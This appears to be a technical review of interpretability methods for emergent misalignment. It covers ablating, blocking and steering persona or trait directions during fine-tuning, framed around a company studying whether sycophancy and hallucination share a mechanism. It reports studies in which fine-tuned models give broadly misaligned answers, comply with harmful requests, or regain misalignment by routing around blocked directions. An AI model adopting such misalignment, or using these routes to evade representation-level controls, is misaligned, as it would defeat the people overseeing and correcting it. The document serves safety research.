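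The heads therefore seem to carry something largely interchangeable among the three fine-tunes. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a fourth model on harmless medical advice but don't report using it as a donor, so heads from any fine-tune on advice, even harmless advice, might recover part of the effect. All three harmful datasets also consist of advice, and Li and colleagues find similar directions for that kind of data, so the heads might not transfer to a model trained on insecure code.

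### Persona features that induce and features that suppress

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that harmful fine-tuning strengthens. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separate copies on sound advice from the same field. They then selected as candidates the features that were more active in the harmful version. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions, instead of comparing one with the original model, cancels out changes that come from the subject matter alone.

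They then added candidate features to the sound models and subtracted them from the harmful ones. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers for two features of Gemma 3 27B.

| Feature | Added to a sound model | Subtracted: medical | Subtracted: legal | Subtracted: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (harmful models unchanged) | n/a | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| requests for an uncensored or evil persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
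| AI takeover and space colonisation | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

The second feature caused hardly any misalignment, but subtracting it reduced misalignment more than subtracting the first did in two of the three harmful models. The researchers conclude that how strongly a feature induces misalignment doesn't predict how strongly it can suppress it. How far fine-tuning had shifted a feature didn't predict its effect either, so a large rise in the company's sycophancy projection wouldn't show that the model's behaviour depends on the sycophancy direction.

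Subtraction is less precise than ablation because it removes a fixed amount, which may push the activation below its value before fine-tuning. The researchers also report the best strength for each feature, and their random control tested only adding features. Changing a feature that isn't the cause can also suppress misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B trained on medical advice, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. Likewise, if the company subtracts sycophancy until hallucination disappears, it may have hidden the problem by making the model more cautious. Restoring the activation to its value before fine-tuning avoids this because it can only undo changes that fine-tuning made.

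### Using the same designs for two traits

The company can adapt Haseeb and Tahir's attention-head study, which compared three fine-tunes, to compare two traits. It would rank the heads by how far each one turns the original model's activations towards the sycophancy direction, then rank them again for the hallucination direction. The two directions should come from different texts, or they may agree for the same reason that the three misalignment directions did.

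It then restores three groups of heads in the fine-tuned model: those on both lists, those only on the sycophancy list, and those only on the hallucination list. As a control for each group, it also restores random sets of heads from the same layers. If restoring the shared heads lowers both traits and restoring the other two groups has little effect, the traits probably depend on the same components. If restoring the heads on only one list lowers only that list's trait, and restoring the shared heads has little effect, the traits rose through different components.

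A single attention head can write two unrelated signals at once, so two traits can depend on the same heads without sharing a variable. The company can narrow this down by restoring only the part of the heads' output along direction a, then only the part along direction b. If each part affects only its own trait, the heads carry a separate signal for each trait.

The transfer test requires two more fine-tunes, one on flattering conversations with accurate facts and one on neutral conversations with invented facts. The company puts the common heads from the flattery model into the invention model and calculates how much of their effect on hallucination remains. If close to 100% remains, that would suggest that flattery and invention use the same signal. Heads from a neutral fine-tune should preserve much less of the effect.

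The feature method extends to two traits in the same way. The company compares its fine-tuned model with a neutral one and resets the strengthened features, one at a time, to their levels in the neutral model. It can then sort the features by whether resetting them lowers sycophancy, hallucination or both. Those that affect both are candidates for a shared mechanism, provided that resetting them doesn't also lower many unrelated traits.

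### Why a null result is weak

If hallucination stays at 45 after the company restores the sycophancy direction, the rise may not depend on that direction, or the ablation may have been incomplete.

Ablating a direction can miss a real dependence if the model also encodes the same information elsewhere. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, studied how three models distinguish moral questions about rules from those about consequences. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a direction for this distinction at layer 10 shifted moral judgments strongly, by more than one standard deviation for some kinds of question. Ablating it at the same layer had almost no selective effect. Shi suggests that the model encodes the distinction in several places, and claims only that the direction is sufficient to change judgments, not that it is necessary.

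That gap also has simpler explanations. The steering added 60 units, while ablation can remove only what is there, which may be much less. After ablation at one layer, later layers can also recompute the distinction from other tokens. The company's tests would have the same mismatch in size if it added a large multiple of a in one and removed 4 units in the other, so it should compare the two at equal size.

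A model can also compensate for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on general text and found noisy, incomplete compensation in many later layers of several models.

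Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation exists before the ablation. They say a later component constantly opposes the main one in proportion to its signal, so removing the main signal also removes the opposition. This affects how to interpret a small drop after ablation. Suppose a component adds 10 points of hallucination. If a backup adds 6 points only when that component is missing, ablation lowers the score from 10 to 6. If instead a second component subtracts 6 points whenever the first is active, the score starts at 4 and ablation lowers it to 0. The score falls by 4 points in both cases, but in the first the backup hides most of the component's normal effect, while in the second the drop correctly measures the net effect.

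To test this, the researchers changed the main signal in steps in four models that judged whether statements were true. The response should bend if a backup switches on when the signal disappears, and follow a straight line if the opposition is constant. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to its strength: 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the models. The researchers had picked these 81 for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. A judgment of true or false is also much simpler than a trait. The company can use the same method by restoring the sycophancy projection in steps of one unit, from 12 down to 8, and checking whether hallucination falls steadily.

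A trait's computation may also be spread across too many components for a small ablation to remove. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied refusal and sycophancy separately in an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. After an ablation suppressed refusal, restoring only the projection on the refusal direction recovered almost all of the lost signal. A compact set of components computed that projection. For sycophancy, the set was broader and reproduced the computation only in part. Removing a few heads could therefore leave much of the company's sycophancy direction intact, whereas ablating the direction itself removes whatever the heads write along it.

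An ablation can also fail to remove its target. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to clear a subspace, then extracted the subspace again from the edited model. About 97% of the re-extracted subspace lay inside the space the edit should have cleared, and a dose no larger than before brought the misalignment back. The company should measure the projection after its own intervention, at that layer and at later ones.

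A null result on the other trait is most useful when the intervention succeeds on the target trait. If restoring *a* brings sycophancy from 60 back to about 20 while hallucination stays within a few points of 45, the intervention clearly worked. The rise in hallucination then doesn't depend on whatever made the model sycophantic, unless a backup mechanism sustains hallucination alone. If neither trait changes, the company has learned almost nothing.

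### When the direction no longer fits

The company may have extracted its sycophancy direction from the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents sycophancy. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a related effect from prompting, where the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character the model played. These changes were accompanied by differences in steering and detector performance. If training on customer conversations has turned a neutral assistant into an eager salesperson, the old direction may be a poor match for how the model now represents sycophancy.

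Ablation can remove only a limited share of a trait's rise if the ablated direction fits the fine-tuned model poorly. Suppose fine-tuning moved the activations along a new sycophancy direction whose cosine with the old one is c. Ablating the old direction removes only c² of that movement, as measured along the new direction. With a cosine of 0.8 it removes 64%, and with 0.5 only 25%. So if ablation removes 25% of the rise in hallucination, the whole rise could still depend on sycophancy, because the company may have used an outdated vector.

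Extracting the direction again from the fine-tuned model improves the fit, but the new vector will include some of the hallucination direction if the model's flattering answers now also contain more invented facts. The company can reduce this risk by having both models read the same answers, with checked facts in both the flattering and neutral versions. It can then restore each vector separately, followed by the plane that contains both. The random control for the plane should also be two-dimensional.

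## Blocking one trait's direction during fine-tuning

To test whether hallucination could have risen without the sycophancy direction, the company can repeat the fine-tune from its original model on the same conversations, blocking that direction throughout. If hallucination still climbs from 15 to 45, the rise didn't need the direction. Removing the direction from the finished model doesn't test this, because it shows only how much hallucination depends on the direction after training.

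### Repeating the fine-tune

The block applies the ablation operation at every training step. Setting the reference value r to 0 removes the component along the sycophancy direction a throughout training. The company can also take r from a frozen copy of the original model run on the same text, which holds the projection at its original value. This disrupts the model less than zeroing does. If the projection is normally 8, zeroing it forces training to make up for the 8 missing units as well as to learn the conversations.

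Either way, the later layers receive the same projection whatever the trained weights do. The error signal that updates the weights also can't reach the earlier layers along direction a, so training doesn't push the activations that way. As with ablation, the company should block the direction at several layers. After training, it switches the block off and scores the answers.

If hallucination reaches only 21 in the blocked run, the block has prevented 80% of the rise, less whatever share random directions prevent.

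Blocking a trait's direction during fine-tuning tests co-movement more directly than steering does. Steering may add a change that fine-tuning never made, whereas the blocked run uses the same data and number of steps and prevents only changes along the suspected direction. But the blocked run is a new training run, and it may produce the same behaviour through a mechanism that the first run didn't use.

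The method comes from concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as ablating labelled concept directions from the residual stream during fine-tuning. The directions come from comparing the original model with a completed fine-tune, and a person then picks the unwanted ones. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

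The human selection mattered. Nadaf reports that ablating the leading directions without it also removed the misalignment, but kept the model from learning its intended task. A fall in hallucination is therefore poor evidence until the company knows what else the model failed to learn.

### A subspace extracted before any fine-tuning

Nadaf's July 2026 study is the fullest test of this kind. It examines broad misalignment after training on bad advice rather than two named traits, but reckless advice on one topic and misbehaviour on all other topics increase together during the same fine-tune.

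Nadaf extracted the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model answered a question under a neutral prompt, then processed its answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical token for token, the difference in activations reflected the prompts' descriptions of the writer.

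Nadaf did this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 layers. For each domain, the four perpendicular directions that best summarised the differences formed a persona subspace. The overlap of two such subspaces is

overlap = (1/4) Σ (u_i·v_j)²

where u_i and v_j are the unit vectors that span them and the sum runs over all 16 pairs. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces would average 4/5,120, or 0.0008, in this model. The persona subspaces averaged 0.513, and the six pairs of domains ranged only from 0.479 to 0.545.

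A shared writing style could produce such an overlap, so Nadaf built style subspaces in the same way, from contrasts such as formal versus casual writing. The style subspaces overlapped even more across domains (0.801). But the common part of the persona subspaces had an overlap of only 0.182 with the common part of the style subspaces, so most of what the persona subspaces shared was not style.

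The company could borrow this design by giving the model the same answer twice, attributed first to a flatterer and then to a candid adviser. That way, the sycophancy direction can't pick up invented facts from the answers. It may still pick up other things the model associates with flatterers, and only an intervention can show whether the direction affects behaviour.

### Removing the subspace, and adding it

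Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting a version of the subspace out of the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. The projection was off during testing. In a separate pair of experiments, Nadaf filtered the weight updates instead of the activations.

| Training condition | Broadly misaligned answers | Reckless answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tune | 27.7% | 90% |
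| persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0% |
| random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89% |
| two types of weight matrix trained, no filter | 26.7% | 80% |
| same, updates along the subspace removed | 26.6% | 82% |
| same, only updates along the subspace kept | 11.5% | 51% |

The first three rows each pool three training runs and 2,100 answers. With the subspace removed, the model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of test questions. The misalignment rate rose to only 0.024% after a second pass through the data, and was also zero when the model was trained on extreme-sports advice.

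The random control is weaker than it looks because the random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but the two weren't matched for how much the model uses them. Another check partly addresses this. The persona subspace overlapped with a known direction for the model's default assistant character (average cosine 0.565). Nadaf removed that overlap, repeated the experiment, and still found no misalignment.

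For the opposite test, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning. The added vector's length was a fraction of the activations' typical length.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

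A random vector of equal length produced no misalignment up to a dose of 0.30. With the trait's direction, the misalignment rate collapsed at 0.50 because few answers were still coherent, and only coherent answers can count as misaligned. Of those few, 87% were misaligned. These results are strong evidence that the direction can produce the behaviour. However, the steering test added one direction, while the removal test blocked up to four at each layer, so the two tests don't establish that any one direction is both necessary and sufficient.

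Removing the weight updates along the subspace had no effect on misalignment. This stops the trained matrices from writing along the subspace directly, but later layers can still turn their other outputs into activity along it. Keeping only the updates along the subspace lowered misalignment to 11.5%, but it also weakened the trained behaviour. The company should block activations along the sycophancy direction, because removing weight updates along it could leave hallucination at 45 even if the rise depended entirely on that direction.

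Three edits to the weights after training also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component of the weight change, which was only 0.3% of the total. All three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way, so a different translation might succeed.

### Did the block stop the model from learning?

The main objection to the study is that removing the subspace also eliminated the reckless financial advice that the training data taught, as the table shows. Nadaf had required this behaviour to stay within 5 percentage points of its usual level, but it fell by 90 points. The model may therefore have shown no broad misalignment simply because the projection prevented it from learning the data.

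Two results bear on this, but neither settles it. The model's answers stayed coherent, which shows only that the model still worked. A fine-tune on harmless data also kept its trained behaviour at 100% under the same projection, but Nadaf explains that this result is nearly automatic because both measurements come from one alignment score. An answer counts as broadly misaligned below 30 points and as reckless in the trained domain below 50. Anything that makes all answers look well aligned will therefore remove the reckless ones and leave the harmless ones untouched.

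Nadaf suggests that reckless financial advice may itself be part of the disposition that the subspace carries, so both behaviours vanished because they share a mechanism. That is plausible, but both would also have vanished if the intervention had blocked learning, or if the model had lost the ability to play any bad character. Nadaf didn't test whether the model could still play such a character on request, which could help distinguish these explanations.

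The rest of the evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one model of one size and one adaptation method (LoRA), and the random control is a single random subspace reused across training runs. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a finished chat model, so it could come from chat training rather than pretraining.

The company can avoid the main problem by measuring something that the conversations teach but that is neither flattery nor invention, such as correct answers about its products. Some hypothetical outcomes:

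| Run | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Correct product answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 20 | 15 | 40% |
| ordinary fine-tune | 60 | 45 | 90% |
| random direction blocked | 59 | 44 | 89% |
| sycophancy blocked: both traits stay low | 23 | 20 | 88% |
| sycophancy blocked: only sycophancy stays low | 23 | 43 | 88% |
| sycophancy blocked: little learned | 21 | 17 | 45% |
| sycophancy blocked: block ineffective | 57 | 44 | 89% |

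The company can learn much about hallucination only if sycophancy stays low and the product answers improve. If hallucination still rises, its rise didn't depend on sycophancy. If it stays low, the two traits may share a mechanism, or sycophancy may cause hallucination. The company can distinguish these explanations by blocking the hallucination direction b in another run. If sycophancy is the cause, it should still reach about 60. The company should also block only the part of the sycophancy direction a at right angles to b, to check whether the overlap between the directions alone explains the result.

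Drake and Eberstadt came closer to a selective result, again with misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a LoRA adapter and ablated a misalignment direction throughout training. This model gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when a random direction was ablated. They conclude that it kept the narrow skill of writing insecure code, since 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% in the random control. But they report 27.8% for the ordinary run. If all three figures use the same measure, ablating either direction weakened the skill considerably, and ablating the misalignment direction weakened it only slightly more. Each condition was trained only once.

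The clearest separation comes from a penalty instead of a hard block. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalised any increase in these features over a frozen copy of the original model:

total loss = training loss + λ Σ max(0, z − z_original)²

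Here z is a feature's activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For features that misalignment lowers, the penalty applies to decreases in z. Averaged over six kinds of training data, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% and the trained behaviour, such as bad financial advice, by only 4% in relative terms. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. Penalising random features did not reproduce the effect.

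This shows that a narrow bad habit and broad misalignment can be separated, so Nadaf's double collapse was not inevitable. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected their features for their effect on misalignment, the behaviour they wanted to prevent. The company needs to choose what to block by its effect on sycophancy alone, because if it also selects for an effect on hallucination, a fall in hallucination will be weak evidence about whether the traits share a mechanism.

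### Adding or subtracting a direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt report a result that seems to contradict all of this. They trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the misalignment direction during training. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. With random directions of equal length, the rate stayed between 15.5% and 19.4%. Nadaf cites this experiment in an appendix and gives a rise from about 24% to about 51% in one run, which matches the first of the three.

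A possible reason is that the weights learn to compensate for the steering. Suppose the training answers fit best when the later layers receive a projection of 12, and the original model supplies 8. If the company subtracts 4 during training, the weights have to supply 16 to reach 12, and they still supply 16 once the steering stops. If the company adds 4 instead, the total is already 12 and the weights can stay at 8. A block fixes the projection that reaches later layers whatever the weights supply, so there is nothing to compensate for along that direction.

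Nadaf likewise attributes the conflict to the difference between subtracting a fixed amount and projecting a direction out, noting that ablation reduced misalignment from the same medical data in Drake and Eberstadt's own work. But that ablation was applied to a larger model after training, so the comparison changes the timing and the model as well as the operation. Drake and Eberstadt instead attribute the conflict to the openly harmful data. They think that with such data, misalignment is part of a solution spread across many weights. However, Nadaf's financial-advice data was also openly harmful, and blocking prevented misalignment there, which favours Nadaf's explanation. None of these studies compares the two operations during training with everything else held equal.

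Preventative steering means adding the unwanted direction during training. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but made the model hallucinate more. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level of about 20, and accuracy still reached 79%. When they instead subtracted the vector from the finished model until hallucination was equally low, accuracy fell to 37%.

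That is selective for one trait, since the model learned most of the task without the side effect. However, preventative steering is a flawed test of what caused a trait to rise. When Chen and Arditi trained on harmless medical answers, which didn't raise sycophancy or hallucination, adding either trait's vector still pushed that trait's score down to about zero. This is expected, because if the data fit best at 8 and the steering supplies 4, the weights need to supply only the other 4. A low score after preventative steering may therefore mean that the method suppressed the trait, not that it blocked the cause of the rise.

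*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the company's. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that raised hallucination, added the hallucination vector during training, and measured a second behaviour, compliance with harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | With the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
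|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Compliance changed much more than hallucination, the target. Most of the drop in compliance came at strengths where hallucination still scored above 96, so reduced hallucination can't easily explain it. The vector may contain something that affects refusal separately. The hallucination score was also so close to its maximum that it could have hidden a real change in the underlying variable.

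On another set of unsafe prompts, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of requests. Adding the sycophancy vector in separate fine-tunes on sycophantic data had smaller effects, and their direction varied by test. The study has only one run per setting and no random-vector condition, so it doesn't show how much of the change was specific to either vector. It also reports trait scores only for the trait whose vector was added, so it doesn't show whether preventing sycophancy would prevent hallucination.

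### The result depends on the fine-tuning method

Whether a trait's rise depends on a direction can also vary with the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with adapters of different ranks. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. The change in activations had a cosine of +0.17 with the misalignment direction at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with all the weights trained. Blocking that direction would remove part of the change in the low-rank runs, but with all the weights trained there would be almost no shift toward it to prevent.

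Their explanation is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing misaligned character that happens to fit the data. A measurement of the training loss supports this. In the original model, a small push in the misalignment direction lowered the loss on insecure code more than the loss on secure code, while a random push had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, a push in the misalignment direction hardly changed the loss.

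The pattern has exceptions. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misalignment in about 22% of answers, and the smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low rank. Nghiem and colleagues also found a different pattern, in which the main direction of change stayed nearly the same at every rank and with full fine-tuning. They used different data and a different measure, so both results may be right.

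The company should therefore run its blocked fine-tune with the same method and rank that produced the original rise. Spillover, likewise, may not carry over from one training method to another. The company can also make the loss measurement first, which takes far less compute than a second fine-tune. If a small push along the sycophancy direction doesn't lower the loss on the customer conversations any more than a random push does, the loss put little immediate pressure on training to use that direction.

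### How training gets around a block

When one direction is blocked, training can still lower the loss by moving activations in other directions. Suppose a behaviour depends on the projection onto w = 0.6a + 0.8e, where a is the blocked direction and e is at right angles to it, and fitting the training data requires this projection to rise by 4. Ordinary training could move the activations 4 units along w, which includes 2.4 units along a. With a blocked, training could move them 5 units along e instead, which gives the same rise (5 × 0.8 = 4). The behaviour would be just as strong, with no change in the projection onto a.

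In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, the penalty worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually came back over further passes, even at high penalty strengths. They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or layer 20 might carry the same signal along directions that the 20 features didn't cover.

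The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which is some evidence against the first explanation. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so changes in those layers weren't necessary. It disappeared when they replaced the layer 20 activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model generated its answers. They also found new features at layer 20 that could steer misalignment, and penalising these along with the old ones kept the rate of misalignment lower. Together, these results suggest that the misalignment returned through other directions in layer 20.

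Nadaf's hard projection showed no such return after a second pass, perhaps because a hard block is more difficult to get around than a penalty. But the projected model never gave the narrow bad advice either. If it couldn't learn to give that advice, longer training had no initial learning to build on, and the two studies' results don't really conflict.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes three things that can happen to a concept when training acts against its direction. The concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a form that no single direction reveals. For example, a coordinate might be 0 when the concept is absent, and either +3 or −3, equally often, when it is present. The coordinate's average is 0 in both cases, so the difference in means is zero, but its square separates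 the two cases perfectly. In most of the settings tested, a newly fitted linear detector could still find the concept.

The company should therefore judge the block by how sycophantic the answers are, not by the projection on a, which the block directly controls. If sycophancy reaches 57 despite the block, training has raised it by another route, and a rise in hallucination doesn't show whether the two traits are linked. The company can then extract a new sycophancy direction from the blocked model, block both directions and train again. It has to use its own model for this because a direction from a different fine-tune can have the opposite effect, as Li and colleagues found with insecure code.

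Each added direction also leaves the model less to learn with, so the control has to block the same number of random directions. The company should save checkpoints and score both traits at each one. If sycophancy stays near 20 early on and returns later, the early checkpoints are the informative ones, provided the model had learned the product answers by that point.
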